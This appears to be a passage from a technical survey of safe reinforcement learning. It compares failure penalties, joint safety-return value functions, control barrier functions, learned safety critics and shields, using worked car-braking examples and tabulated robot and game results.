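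Tayal and Nambi also varied the threshold for the simulated car. Raising δ from 0 to 0.05 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.82 and raised success from 42% to 46%. At 0.15, the cost was 0.08 and success was 41%. Small shifts in the values can therefore have a large effect. However, these figures do not fit the main results, where the same task has 32% success and a cost of 1.3 at δ = 0.2. Tayal and Nambi ran all their tests in simulators and expect to have to retune δ for real robots.

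### A large enough penalty for failure

The simplest way to combine reward and safety is to subtract a fixed penalty p from the reward when the system fails, then use ordinary reinforcement learning. Engineers often choose p by trial and error. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite threshold p* exists for systems without randomness, provided that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within a fixed number of steps T. For any penalty above p*, every optimal policy stays safe whenever it can and earns the highest return available to a safe policy.

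The penalty has to outweigh everything the system could gain on the way to failure. For discrete time steps, a sufficient threshold is

p* = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + D/γ − V_min] / γᵀ

Here R is the highest reward per step in doomed states, and V_min is the lowest return the best safe policy earns from any safe state. D is the highest reward for a step that leaves the safe set minus the lowest reward for a step that stays inside. Dividing by γᵀ compensates for discounting, which shrinks a penalty that arrives T steps later.

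If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the least favourable values are R = 1, D = 1 and V_min = 0. The threshold is then:

| Longest time to failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| 30 steps | 253 | 38 |
| 100 steps | 418,000 | 177 |

A learner that discounts the future heavily therefore needs a very large penalty if failures develop slowly. The formula gives a sufficient penalty rather than the minimum, so a designer who knows more about the system may be able to use a smaller one. If states just outside the safe set can take arbitrarily long to fail, the formula gives no finite value.

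In theory, a larger penalty never reduces the return, because an optimal safe policy never incurs it. But Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can discourage exploration and make the calculations numerically unstable. A sufficiently large penalty also pushes the values of all doomed states below those of all safe states, so a single threshold can separate them. The values still measure return, so they do not give the safety margin in metres.

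The result depends on allowing no risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which a risky action earns a reward but leads to failure, and the risk limit permits it 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the action gives the same score, so training doesn't favour 10% over 100%. The car's multiplier hovered around 0.185 for a similar reason, since coasting and accelerating have equal scores at that value.

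### Taking the smaller of return and safety value

Rao and colleagues combine the two goals inside the value function. Leaving out randomness and the adversary, their *joint Bellman operator* is

Q_joint(s,a) = (1 − γ) min{r(s,a), g(s)} + γ min{r(s,a) + max over a′ of Q_joint(s′,a′), Q(s,a)}

The policy chooses the action with the highest Q_joint. The algorithm simultaneously learns Q(s,a), the safety value under that same policy. The safety value caps the return, so later reward cannot make up for an action that leads to failure. If the safety value is higher than the return, the cap has no effect and the policy optimises for reward.

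This comparison requires a common scale. Suppose the returns for braking, coasting and accelerating are 30, 40 and 44 points, and ignore discounting. Rao and colleagues multiply the margin by a constant K, which multiplies the safety values of 12, 2 and −3.4 m by K too. The smaller of return and scaled safety value is then:

| K | Brake | Coast | Accelerate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | −3.4 | Brake |
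| 10 | 30 | 20 | −34 | Brake |
| 20 | 30 | 40 | −68 | Coast |

At K = 1, the safety value alone determines the action, and the car brakes. At K = 20, the cap no longer lowers the value of coasting, so the car chooses the faster of the two safe actions. If the critic then halves the safety values, the result is the same as at K = 10 and the car brakes unnecessarily.

A large K makes false-safe errors more dangerous. If every safety value is 4 m too high, accelerating gets a value of 0.6 m instead of −3.4 m. At K = 20 this gives a cap of 12 points, and the car still coasts. At K = 100 the cap is 60 points, which is above the return of 44, so the car accelerates. As K grows, whether the cap rules out an action comes to depend only on the sign of the action's safety value.

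The theory nevertheless calls for a large K. Rao and colleagues prove that it is sufficient to have

K ≥ (2 − γ)R_max / ((1 − γ)m)

where R_max is the largest reward per step and m is the smallest unscaled safety value that the safe policies considered in the proof have anywhere in the safe set. This keeps the cap above any return the policy could earn while it stays safe. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and m = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. For the car, m is zero because the safe set includes states from which it stops exactly at the wall, so no finite K is sufficient. In such cases, the lost return shrinks to zero as K grows, as long as policies that keep a tiny margin can do almost as well as the best safe policy.

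With a large enough K, the policy provably converges to the highest return any safe policy can achieve, even under the worst disturbance. The proof covers finite systems with a separate stored value for each combination of state, action and disturbance. It also assumes that the safety critic learns much faster than the joint critic, that the estimates get close enough to values that separate safe from unsafe actions, and that the safety critic keeps identifying unsafe actions. The proof does not guarantee safety during training.

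Rao and colleagues first tested the method without neural networks, on a double integrator with 60,379 states. The reward drew the system towards a point beyond the safe limit. The table shows how much return each method lost on average compared with the best safe policy. None of the methods violated the limit.

| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Highest-return action among those the safety critic accepts | 0.30 |
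| Least-restrictive filter | 0.45 |
| Joint operator, K = 20,000 | 0 |
| Joint operator, K = 10,000 | 0.54 |
| Joint operator, K = 5,000 | 1.11 |
| Joint operator, K = 1,000 | 5.61 |

Halving K from 20,000 to 10,000 was enough to make the joint policy worse than an ordinary filter, even with exact values.

The neural-network version, JointSAC, used much smaller values of K, from 200 to 1,200. Rao and colleagues scaled K to the maximum return of each task and chose the largest value that caused no violations or unstable training. They also raised the safety critic's discount factor from 0.85 to 0.99 during training. The safety critic's learning rate was only twice that of the joint critic, whereas the proof requires this ratio to grow without limit.

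JointSAC was tested on 11 simulated robot tasks in which an adversary pushed the robot's body, with 1,500 test runs per task. Each step with a violation added 1 to the cost. The table shows average return, with average cost in brackets, for four of the tasks.

| Task | JointSAC | Least-restrictive filter | PPO with a multiplier | SAC with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
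| Two-legged walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 2,238 (0.00) | 1,152 (0.00) | 2,296 (0.36) | 1,687 (0.47) |
| Walker with a speed limit | 2,057 (0.02) | 576 (0.21) | 1,178 (1.52) | 433 (0.60) |

JointSAC's highest average cost on any task was 0.03, on the hopper. Tuning K on each task to avoid violations probably helped keep costs this low. In a separate test with K between 200 and 2,000, returns generally rose with K and safety changed little, but training on the walker became unstable at high values of K.

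JointSAC's main advantage over the filter was its higher return. Both methods had an average cost that rounded to zero on seven of the 11 tasks, but JointSAC had a higher return on ten. The filter was correcting a policy trained without regard to safety, which repeatedly proposed actions that would leave the safe set. A policy trained with the filter in place might have lost less return.

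## Control barrier functions compared with learned safety values

A least-restrictive filter intervenes only when an action would make failure unavoidable, and then it applies its strongest correction. A *control barrier function* (CBF) lets a filter intervene earlier and more gently by limiting how fast a measure of safety may fall. Engineers usually design CBFs by hand from a model of the system. But the exact safety value is itself a CBF, so a filter can also use a learned critic to intervene gradually.

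### The barrier condition

A barrier h(s) must have two properties. Every state with h(s) ≥ 0 lies outside the failure set, and from each of these states some action leads to a next state s′ with

h(s′) ≥ β(h(s))

Here β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r, which sets how much of the present value must remain after one step. If β(r) = 0.5r, the value can halve at each step but never drop below zero. A system that starts with h ≥ 0 and always satisfies the condition therefore never fails.

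The filter chooses the permitted action nearest to the proposed one:

minimise ‖a − a_proposed‖² over all actions a with h(s′) ≥ β(h(s))

If the proposed action meets the condition, it passes unchanged.

The safety margin g is usually not a barrier. A car 1 m from the wall at 10 m/s has a positive margin, but it will travel 7.5 m in the next second even under full braking. A designer has to account for speed, as drivers do when they keep two seconds' distance. That rule gives h = d − 2v, which is a valid barrier for a car that never exceeds 12.5 m/s, because full braking then never lowers h.

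The two-second rule covers only part of the safe set, however. At 10 m/s it requires 20 m of road, twice what the car needs to stop. With 22 m of road, h is 2 m, and a filter using β(r) = 0.5r would brake at 3.6 m/s², even though the car could stop with 12 m left.

At higher speeds the rule is no longer a valid barrier. A car 30 m from the wall at 15 m/s has h = 0 and could stop with 7.5 m left. After one second of full braking, it is 17.5 m away at 10 m/s and h is −2.5 m, so it has broken the rule even though it is still safe. Massiani and colleagues note more generally that a system may be unable to stay inside an arbitrary part of the safe set, and that finding a valid barrier can be as hard as designing an optimal controller.

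### Why a hand-made barrier usually needs a model

To check the condition, the filter has to predict h(s′). Most of the literature works in continuous time, where the condition limits the rate of change instead:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

(α can also be a more general increasing function of h.) For the car, take h = V = d − v²/10. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so the condition becomes

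−v − va/5 ≥ −αV, or a ≤ −5 + 5αV/v

When V reaches zero, the formula requires full braking. We can only write it down if we know exactly how the brakes change the speed. The formula is linear in a, as it is for any system whose equations of motion are linear in the action, so a computer can find the nearest permitted action very quickly by solving a *quadratic programme*, a standard type of optimisation problem.

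The designer must know more when there are disturbances such as wind. Oh and colleagues describe two usual ways to handle them in their 2026 paper on robust barriers. One subtracts an upper bound on the harm a disturbance can do, which makes the filter more cautious than necessary. The other searches for the worst disturbance directly, which requires describing how disturbances enter the equations.

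Their pendulum test shows how many safe states a hand-made barrier can exclude. A motor with limited torque holds the pendulum up against a disturbance, and the pendulum fails if it leans more than 60° from upright. The hand-made barrier is valid under these limits, but it accepts an upright pendulum only if it swings at less than about 0.98 rad/s. According to the equations of motion, full torque can catch it at up to about 3.0 rad/s, even against the worst disturbance. The learned critic's safe set nearly matched the exact one. All the filters kept the pendulum safe in 20 runs that started near the edge of their own safe sets, so the learned filter covered more states without losing safety in this test.

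### The safety value as a barrier

The exact V meets both requirements. It is never larger than g, so states with V(s) ≥ 0 have not failed. Because V(s) = min{g(s), max V(s′)}, the best action leads to a state with V(s′) ≥ V(s) ≥ β(V(s)). The barrier therefore covers the whole safe set.

The same reasoning removes the need for a model. Since Q(s,a) = min{g(s), V(s′)}, and g(s) is already at least β(V(s)), the barrier condition on V(s′) holds exactly when

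Q(s,a) ≥ β(V(s))

Both sides of the condition depend only on the present state and action. The critic learned the effect of each action during training, so the filter does not have to predict the next state. When there are disturbances, the left-hand side becomes the lowest Q-value over all permitted disturbances. Oh and colleagues estimate this minimum with a trained disturbance actor.

A designer who wants a buffer of c metres can use V − c as the barrier, because the margin-maximising action never lowers V. Values that measure return allow less choice of threshold. Massiani and colleagues show that, if the failure penalty is large enough and the value function is smooth, subtracting a suitable threshold from such a value also gives a barrier. If the threshold is too high, the result may not be a barrier, because the best path to a high return may first pass through states with lower values.

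Outside the safe set, the constraint with β(r) = 0.5r has no solution. If V is −3.4 m, the constraint requires a Q-value of at least −1.7 m, but the best action has a Q-value of only −3.4 m. The filter then has to use the margin-maximising action instead.

### Braking early or braking late

The car 22 m from the wall at 10 m/s has V = 12 m, so with β(V) = 0.5V the action must keep 6 m of margin. Using the formula for Q from the TD3 example, this means

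2 − 2.5a − 0.1a² ≥ 6

which holds if the car brakes at about 1.7 m/s² or harder. The table follows a driver who tries to coast every second.

| Second | Least-restrictive filter | V afterwards | Barrier filter | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coasts | 2 m | Brakes at 1.7 m/s² | 6 m |
| 2 | Brakes at 5 m/s² | 2 m | Brakes at 2.8 m/s² | 3 m |
| 3 | Brakes at 5 m/s² | 2 m | Brakes at 3.1 m/s² | 1.5 m |
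| 4 | Standing still | 2 m | Brakes at 2.1 m/s² | 0.75 m |

The barrier filter spreads the correction over more time and never brakes harder than 3.1 m/s², but it lets this driver get closer to the wall. It does not reserve a fixed distance from the wall unless the designer adds a buffer.

The choice of β sets how early the filter acts. With β(V) = 0, the constraint becomes the sign test, and the driver may accelerate at up to 0.78 m/s². With β(V) = 0.9V, the car must brake at 4.2 m/s² straight away.

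The right β also depends on how often the controller acts. If V is allowed to halve every second, the factor per decision is 0.5 at one decision a second, but 0.977 at 30 decisions a second.

### Which errors the constraint tolerates

If the critic halves every value, V becomes 6 m and the constraint's threshold becomes 3 m, which corresponds to a true Q-value of 6 m. The car still brakes at 1.7 m/s². Any positive factor cancels, even one that differs from state to state, because Q(s,a) and V(s) are evaluated at the same state. The factors may not cancel in a model-based filter that compares V(s′) with V(s), because they may differ between the two states.

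The scale factor cancels only when β is linear. With β(V) = V²/24, the filter also requires 6 m when V is 12 m. If the critic halves the values, it outputs 6 m instead of 12 m, and the filter requires 36/24 = 1.5 m, which corresponds to a true value of 3 m.

An offset does not cancel. If the critic adds k to every value, the constraint with β(V) = 0.5V becomes

Q + k ≥ 0.5(V + k), or Q ≥ 0.5V − 0.5k

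If the critic adds 4 m to the true V, the action has to keep only 4 m of true margin instead of 6, and the car brakes at 0.8 m/s². This is much better than the sign test, which would allow full acceleration. But if the driver keeps trying to coast, the true V falls from 12 m to 4, then 0, then −2 m, and the crash becomes unavoidable in the third second. With the barrier filter, the car approaches the false boundary more slowly, but that boundary is still 4 m too far out. If the critic instead subtracts 4 m, the car brakes at 2.7 m/s² and never uses the last 4 m of margin.

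Discounting causes a similar delay. At γ = 0.9, the fatal acceleration has a Q-value of 0.9 m and passes the sign test, but the barrier constraint requires at least 6.6 m and rejects it. Over several steps, the barrier filter can still let the car reach states where failure is unavoidable but the discounted value is positive.

When all the signs are correct, distorting the sizes of the positive values affects how gradually the filter corrects actions, but not safety. For any V ≥ 0, the barrier constraint rejects every action that the sign test rejects. If tanh squeezes the car's values, for example, coasting scores 0.964, well above the threshold of 0.5, so the filter intervenes as late as a least-restrictive one.

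Critic errors that affect only some actions cause more trouble for a barrier filter, because it searches for an action that barely meets the safety constraint. Like actor training, this search tends to find actions that the critic overrates. In their racing study, Oh and colleagues found that searching the whole range of steering, throttle and brake commands gave unsatisfactory safety. They instead tested 2,000 mixtures of the driver's action and the margin-maximising one, and used the acceptable mixture closest to the driver's. This limits the search to actions between the driver's and the one that the safety actor has learned to choose.

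### Tests of abrupt and gradual filters

The racing study gives the cleanest comparison because both filters used the same critic. Each driver completed a ten-minute session with the barrier filter (29 people), the conventional filter (29) or no help (25). The barrier filter used β(V) = 0.7V at 30 decisions a second, so V could halve in about 0.07 seconds.

The filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, against 19.7% for the conventional filter with the same critic, but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 versus 0.305). Drivers also felt more in control and found the ride smoother. The filter had significantly fewer failures than driving with no filter. It also had fewer failures than the conventional filter, but this difference was not statistically significant.

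The four-legged robot test described earlier suggests a much larger safety benefit. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the barrier filter, in 38% with the least-restrictive filter and in 16% without a filter. Oh and colleagues argue that last-minute intervention makes errors in the critic more harmful. They also saw the least-restrictive filter switch rapidly between walking and recovery, which kept the robot from making much progress.

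The paper does not state whether both filters used the same critic. Only the barrier filter used the disturbance actor with extra training, and that same actor generated the pushes in all the trials. The barrier filter could therefore predict the pushes, which may explain part of its advantage. Even for this disturbance, 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

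*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* compares both kinds of filter on a robot hand with 16 joints. The hand has to move a rubber duck into a series of positions without dropping it. The critic predicts a distribution of safety values, and the filters use the average of the worst part of that distribution so that they are cautious. The table shows simulated results from 1,024 runs of 50 goals each.

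| Filter | Goals reached | Drops per 100 goals | Time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1 | 154 s |
| Abrupt switch | 79.3% | 8.2 | 154 s |
| Gradual, β(V) = 0.9V | 87.4% | 6.6 | 185 s |
| Gradual, β(V) = 0.95V | 82.0% | 4.8 | 230 s |
| Learned correction | 91.3% | 4.5 | 266 s |

Both gradual filters reached more goals than the abrupt one and dropped the duck less often. However, the abrupt filter in the table averaged the worst 10% of the predicted values, while the gradual ones averaged the worst 30%, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of switching.

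The learned correction, a second actor that adds a small change to each action of the original policy, did better than either. It earns a reward for each step before a drop, and the reward is highest when it changes nothing, so it learns to keep hold of the duck with small changes. Its critic is used only in training and can rely on exact information from the simulator, while the other filters need a critic that works from the robot's own observations. On the real hand, with four different objects, this filter cut drops from 16 to 4 over 1,200 goals but lowered the share of goals reached from 95.2% to 91.5%. The researchers tested the other filters only in simulation with the duck.

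### Barriers during training

A hand-made barrier can also protect a system before it has learned anything. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) placed a barrier filter between the system and a policy being trained with TRPO or DDPG (the predecessor of TD3).

The filter starts with a rough model of the motion. A *Gaussian process*, which predicts a quantity together with its uncertainty, learns the model's errors. The filter then applies the barrier condition to a pessimistic prediction, several standard deviations below the average. As data accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the filter allows more actions.

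If no action meets the condition, the filter accepts the smallest possible shortfall ε. With β(h) = 0.5h and a shortfall of at most 1 m per step, h cannot fall below −2 m, because at −2 m the relaxed condition requires the next value to be at least −1 − 1 = −2 m. This bound assumes that the shortfall is also at most 1 m when h is between −2 m and 0.

With filtering alone, the policy would keep proposing the same unsafe actions. A second network therefore learns the filter's past corrections and adds them to the policy's output, so each update starts from the actions the system actually took.

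Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The method's model overestimated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%, but the filtered learners never left the safe region. By the end of training, the filter no longer had to intervene. In the second test, the learner controlled the fourth of five cars in traffic and had to stay at least 2 m from the cars around it. With the filter, it never violated this limit, while ordinary TRPO and DDPG had collisions in almost every run, even late in training.

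Cheng and colleagues' method guarantees safety with a chosen probability from the first step, but it assumes that someone has already supplied a valid barrier. A safety critic would struggle to provide the same guarantee, because it needs examples of failures before it can predict them.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Certificated Actor-Critic*, put the barrier into the reward instead. Each step earns

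r = min{h(s′) − β(h(s)), 0}

with a linear β. The reward is zero if the action meets the condition and otherwise equals the shortfall. If the car uses h = V and β(V) = 0.5V, braking earns 0, coasting −4 and accelerating −9.4. An ordinary critic learns the discounted sum. From a state with h ≥ 0, a value of exactly zero proves that every later step meets the condition, so the policy stays safe.

The actor first learns only from this reward. It then also learns to reach its goal, but only through changes that do not reduce safety according to the estimated gradient.

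In practice, Xie and colleagues use the reward exp(r), which lies between 0 and 1, because with negative rewards the policy could gain by ending an episode early. The value of a perfectly safe run then depends on its length, and is 99.3 for 500 steps at γ = 0.99. A single shortfall of 4 m at the first step lowers this value by only 0.98, so a critic with an error of 1% could miss the shortfall. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres would also change how much a small shortfall lowers the value.

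The method was tested on a simulated underwater vehicle crossing a pool with nine obstacles. The table shows results from 100 random runs per method.

| Training | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 86% | 11% |
| Both stages, without the restriction on changes | 49% | 51% |
| One reward, half for safety | 48% | 31% |
| One reward, a quarter for safety | 67% | 33% |
| First stage only | – | 18% |

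Restricting the changes clearly helped, but 11% of the runs still ended in a collision. One likely reason is that the barrier depends only on the distance to the nearest detected obstacle. The vehicle moves forward at a constant 0.9 m/s and can only steer, so whether it can avoid an obstacle also depends on its heading. Like the car's distance from the wall, the barrier's value can be positive when a collision is already unavoidable.

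### Choosing between them

| | Hand-made barrier | Learned value, sign test | Learned value, barrier constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at run time | Usually needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Coverage of the safe set | Often only part | All of it, if the values are exact | All of it, if the values are exact |
| Corrections | Gradual | Abrupt | Gradual |
| Basis of the guarantee | A valid barrier and an accurate model | Correct signs | Correct signs |
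| All values halved | No effect with linear β | No effect | No effect with linear β |
| 4 m added to all values | False-safe errors after a few steps | False-safe errors at once | False-safe errors after a few steps |

The guarantee is the main reason to keep designing barriers by hand. Anyone can check with a few lines of algebra that the two-second rule works up to 12.5 m/s, but no comparable check exists for most neural networks. A learned critic needs statistical testing on held-out runs, as described earlier, or a simulator that checks each decision as the system runs.

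For a small system with a reliable model, an engineer can combine the two approaches. A grid solver can compute V almost exactly for up to about six state variables, and a barrier filter based on V covers nearly the whole safe set and corrects gradually. Learning V is most useful for larger systems, such as walking robots, that have neither a grid solution nor a good hand-designed barrier. Adding the barrier constraint to an existing critic requires no retraining, but the engineer still has to check where the critic's values cross zero.

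## Shields and action filters during training and use

If engineers can describe a system and its rules in advance, they can work out the permitted actions before learning starts, without the examples of failure that a safety critic needs. A *shield* is a safety filter built this way, usually over a finite set of states. Later versions replace the system model with a learned critic, so the scale of the safety value matters again.

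### From a specification to a table of allowed actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a temporal logic specification and an abstraction of the environment. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about sequences of events, and the abstraction is a finite model of everything the environment might do.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A program treats this as a game against the environment:

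1. Mark every state that breaks a rule as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if, for every available action, the environment could respond in a way that leads to a lost state.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states change.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a lost state.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the program solves it in less than a second. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow can drain 3 litres.

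A shield's table forbids some safe actions when the model behind it is coarse. Suppose a shield for the car divides the road into 8 m blocks. A car 22 m from the wall is in the block from 16 to 24 m, so the shield has to assume it could be only 16 m away. Coasting at 10 m/s might then leave only 6 m, so the shield forbids it, although coasting from 22 m is safe. With 2 m blocks, the shield would permit coasting, but the table would need four times as many rows.

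The table can be applied before or after the learner chooses an action. Koenighofer et al. (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call these pre-shielding and post-shielding. In pre-shielding, the learner picks from a list of safe actions. In post-shielding, it picks freely and the shield replaces unsafe choices. Post-shielding also works for a finished policy that can't be retrained.

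The guarantee holds from the first step of training and for any learning algorithm, but only if the model includes everything the real system can do. If the tank could lose 2 litres a second, closing the valve at 4 litres could empty it. In the game, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the shield, so the proof doesn't cover such cases.

Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive round a block. With the shield it never crashed, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shield took two seconds to compute because its only input was which walls were within 60 pixels of the car.

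### Shields that allow some risk

When chance plays a part, every action may carry some risk, and a classical shield could end up blocking them all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead. Let p(a) be the lowest probability of failure that any later behaviour can achieve after action a. The shield allows a if

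δp(a) ≤ min over a′ of p(a′)

With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, so the limit is 2% when the safest action has a risk of 1%, and 60% when it has a risk of 30%.

Because this is a ratio, multiplying every probability by the same factor doesn't change which actions the shield blocks, but adding the same amount to each can. If two actions have risks of 1% and 4%, the shield blocks the second. Adding 5 percentage points to both gives 6% and 9%, and the shield then allows the second action.

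*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets an absolute limit on risk. Its shield allows an action if the system can then stay safe for a set number of steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those close to the safest. If every risk estimate were halved, the shield would accept twice the risk.

Both tests assume that the system behaves as safely as possible after the current action, but the learner may take another risk at the next step. Suppose an action fails 1% of the time and otherwise leads back to a safe state. A shield with a 1% limit allows it every time, and after 100 uses the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The tests could instead assume the worst later choices, but the shield might then block every action.

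*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that no shield for probabilistic safety in MDPs can give both the strongest guarantee of safety and the strongest guarantee of freedom. It proposes two compromises that track the risk already taken. An optimistic shield lets the policy act freely until the accumulated risk passes a limit, while a pessimistic shield restricts the policy until it has shown enough safety. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formal guarantee throughout training if the safety-relevant probabilities are known. Its shield enlarges the set of states and actions, which may slow learning.

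Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man. They learned the ghosts' behaviour from observation and calculated the risk of capture over the next ten steps. Errors in the ghost model would have built up over a longer horizon. The table shows results during 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield | Time to build the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
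| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

With three or four ghosts, a ten-step lookahead is too short to keep the agent from being surrounded. The shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340.

The safety model of one maze has about 10¹² states, compared with 10⁵⁰ for the full game, because it leaves out the dots that Pac-Man collects. The dots affect the score but not the danger. The safety model was still too large to analyse at once, so the program checked many smaller models of about a million states each.

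### Shields made from learned failure probabilities

For a robot with a camera or dozens of joints, nobody can write such a table. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) instead train a critic to estimate the probability of failure. Its value is 1 in a failed state and otherwise γ times the average value at the next step. Their method, SQRL, first trains in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. On the target task, the policy may choose only actions whose estimated risk is below a threshold ε. In tests on simulated navigation, a four-legged robot and a robot hand, SQRL had substantially fewer failures than earlier methods while learning new tasks.

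*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy to maximise reward and a recovery policy to minimise estimated risk. When the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold ε, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic that estimates risk is first trained on recorded failures, so the robot does not have to learn only from failures it causes itself. In simulation, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many task successes per failure as the next best method. It achieved three times as many on a real surgical robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles.

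The size of the estimate matters here because ε is an absolute probability. Suppose ε is 10%. If the critic estimates every risk at half its true value, an action that fails 18% of the time gets an estimate of 9%, and the shield allows it. If the critic estimates every risk at double its true value, an action that fails 6% of the time gets an estimate of 12%, and the shield blocks it. As with safety values, moving the threshold can correct a constant factor but not errors that differ between states.

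As with FPI's danger score, discounting makes the shield too lax even when training is perfect. At γ = 0.9, a shield with an ε of 10% allows an action that is certain to cause a failure 22 steps later.

Old data can make the shield too strict. If a random policy collected the data, a careful action may look dangerous because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it already blocks risky actions. This reduces the pessimism, but if the critic still overestimates an action's risk, the error can persist because the shield blocks the action and collects no new data on it.

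Thananjeyan and colleagues state that the protection holds if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk. One advantage of probabilities is that engineers can check them against outcomes. If the critic doesn't discount, about one in ten of the actions it rates at 10% should lead to failure. Checking a rating of 0.1% takes thousands of runs.

### What the actor learns when a filter changes its actions

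A filter also changes the training data. If the car proposes to accelerate but the filter brakes, the next state and reward result from braking. Recovery RL records the proposed action with this outcome, so the task policy learns that unsafe proposals trigger the recovery policy. Otherwise it might keep proposing unsafe actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues considered giving the proposed action either the reward that followed or a penalty. In one grid world, the learner found the best path only when there was no penalty and it ranked three actions, from which the shield took the first safe one. With either option, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

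Continuous actions bring another difficulty. Many filters use *projection*, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. For the car 22 m from the wall at 10 m/s, projection turns every acceleration above about 0.78 m/s² into 0.78. Proposals of 1 and 2 m/s² therefore have the same result, so an actor that proposes 2 gets no signal to lower its proposal, even if gentle coasting would be best.

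*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing* and compares two places to put the filter. When the filter is part of the environment, the critic rates proposed actions. A perfect critic would give all proposals above 0.78 the same value, so its slope there is zero. When the filter is part of the policy, the critic rates only safe actions, and training follows the gradient back through the projection. Above 0.78, a small change in the proposal does not change the executed action, so the gradient is again zero. If the action has several components, such as steering and acceleration, only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary disappears.

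Both arrangements have the same best achievable return, and for some algorithms they are identical in practice. For example, Markgraf and colleagues prove that A2C's updates are the same either way, because A2C estimates only the value of states and never differentiates through the filter.

TD3 follows the critic's slope, so it matters where the filter is placed. Markgraf and colleagues trained it on four simulated tasks, with seven runs each. Putting the filter inside the policy rather than the environment gave slightly better results on a pendulum but clearly worse ones on a quadrotor, a heating system and a navigation task, partly because several runs failed to converge. The environment version probably did better on those three because the critic was imperfect. Its estimates are rarely flat, so some slope remains, whereas the projection inside the policy always removes it.

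A penalty on the distance between the proposed and executed actions restores the missing slope. With a penalty of w times the squared distance, a car that proposes 2 m/s² pays about 1.5w and gains by proposing less. For a filter inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues compared two versions:

- An extra term in the actor's loss penalises the distance at the current step. It can move proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe actions.
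- A second critic predicts all future penalties. It can move proposals into the interior, because it also counts corrections that a proposal would cause later.

The second critic worked better on the pendulum, quadrotor and heating tasks, where safety and reward mostly agree. The simpler loss worked better in navigation, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles. On every task, at least one of the two matched or beat the environment version with a penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

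The least-restrictive filter loses even more information than projection, because it replaces every rejected action with the same margin-maximising one. The whole gradient then becomes zero in the rejected region, including the component along the boundary.

### Training behind a perfect filter

Lost gradients make learning harder, but they don't lower the best return that is possible. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh and colleagues prove three results for training behind a perfect least-restrictive filter:

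1. The system never fails during training, whatever the learner proposes.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards also converges here.
3. If the learned policy comes within ε of the best return possible behind the filter, then with the filter in place it is also within ε of the best safe policy.

The third result holds because the filter replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. The learner's proposals can therefore produce exactly the safe actions, so maximising over them is the same as maximising over all safe actions. The two problems have the same Bellman equation and hence the same best return. This result requires no penalty, and the learner needs no information about the filter.

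A perfect filter must know the full safe set so that it intervenes only when necessary. It must also reject any action with any chance of leaving that set, always have a safe substitute, and stay the same throughout training. A critic that keeps learning alongside the task policy, as in Recovery RL, violates the last condition. The second result also assumes an algorithm with a convergence proof, which TD3 and SAC with neural networks generally lack.

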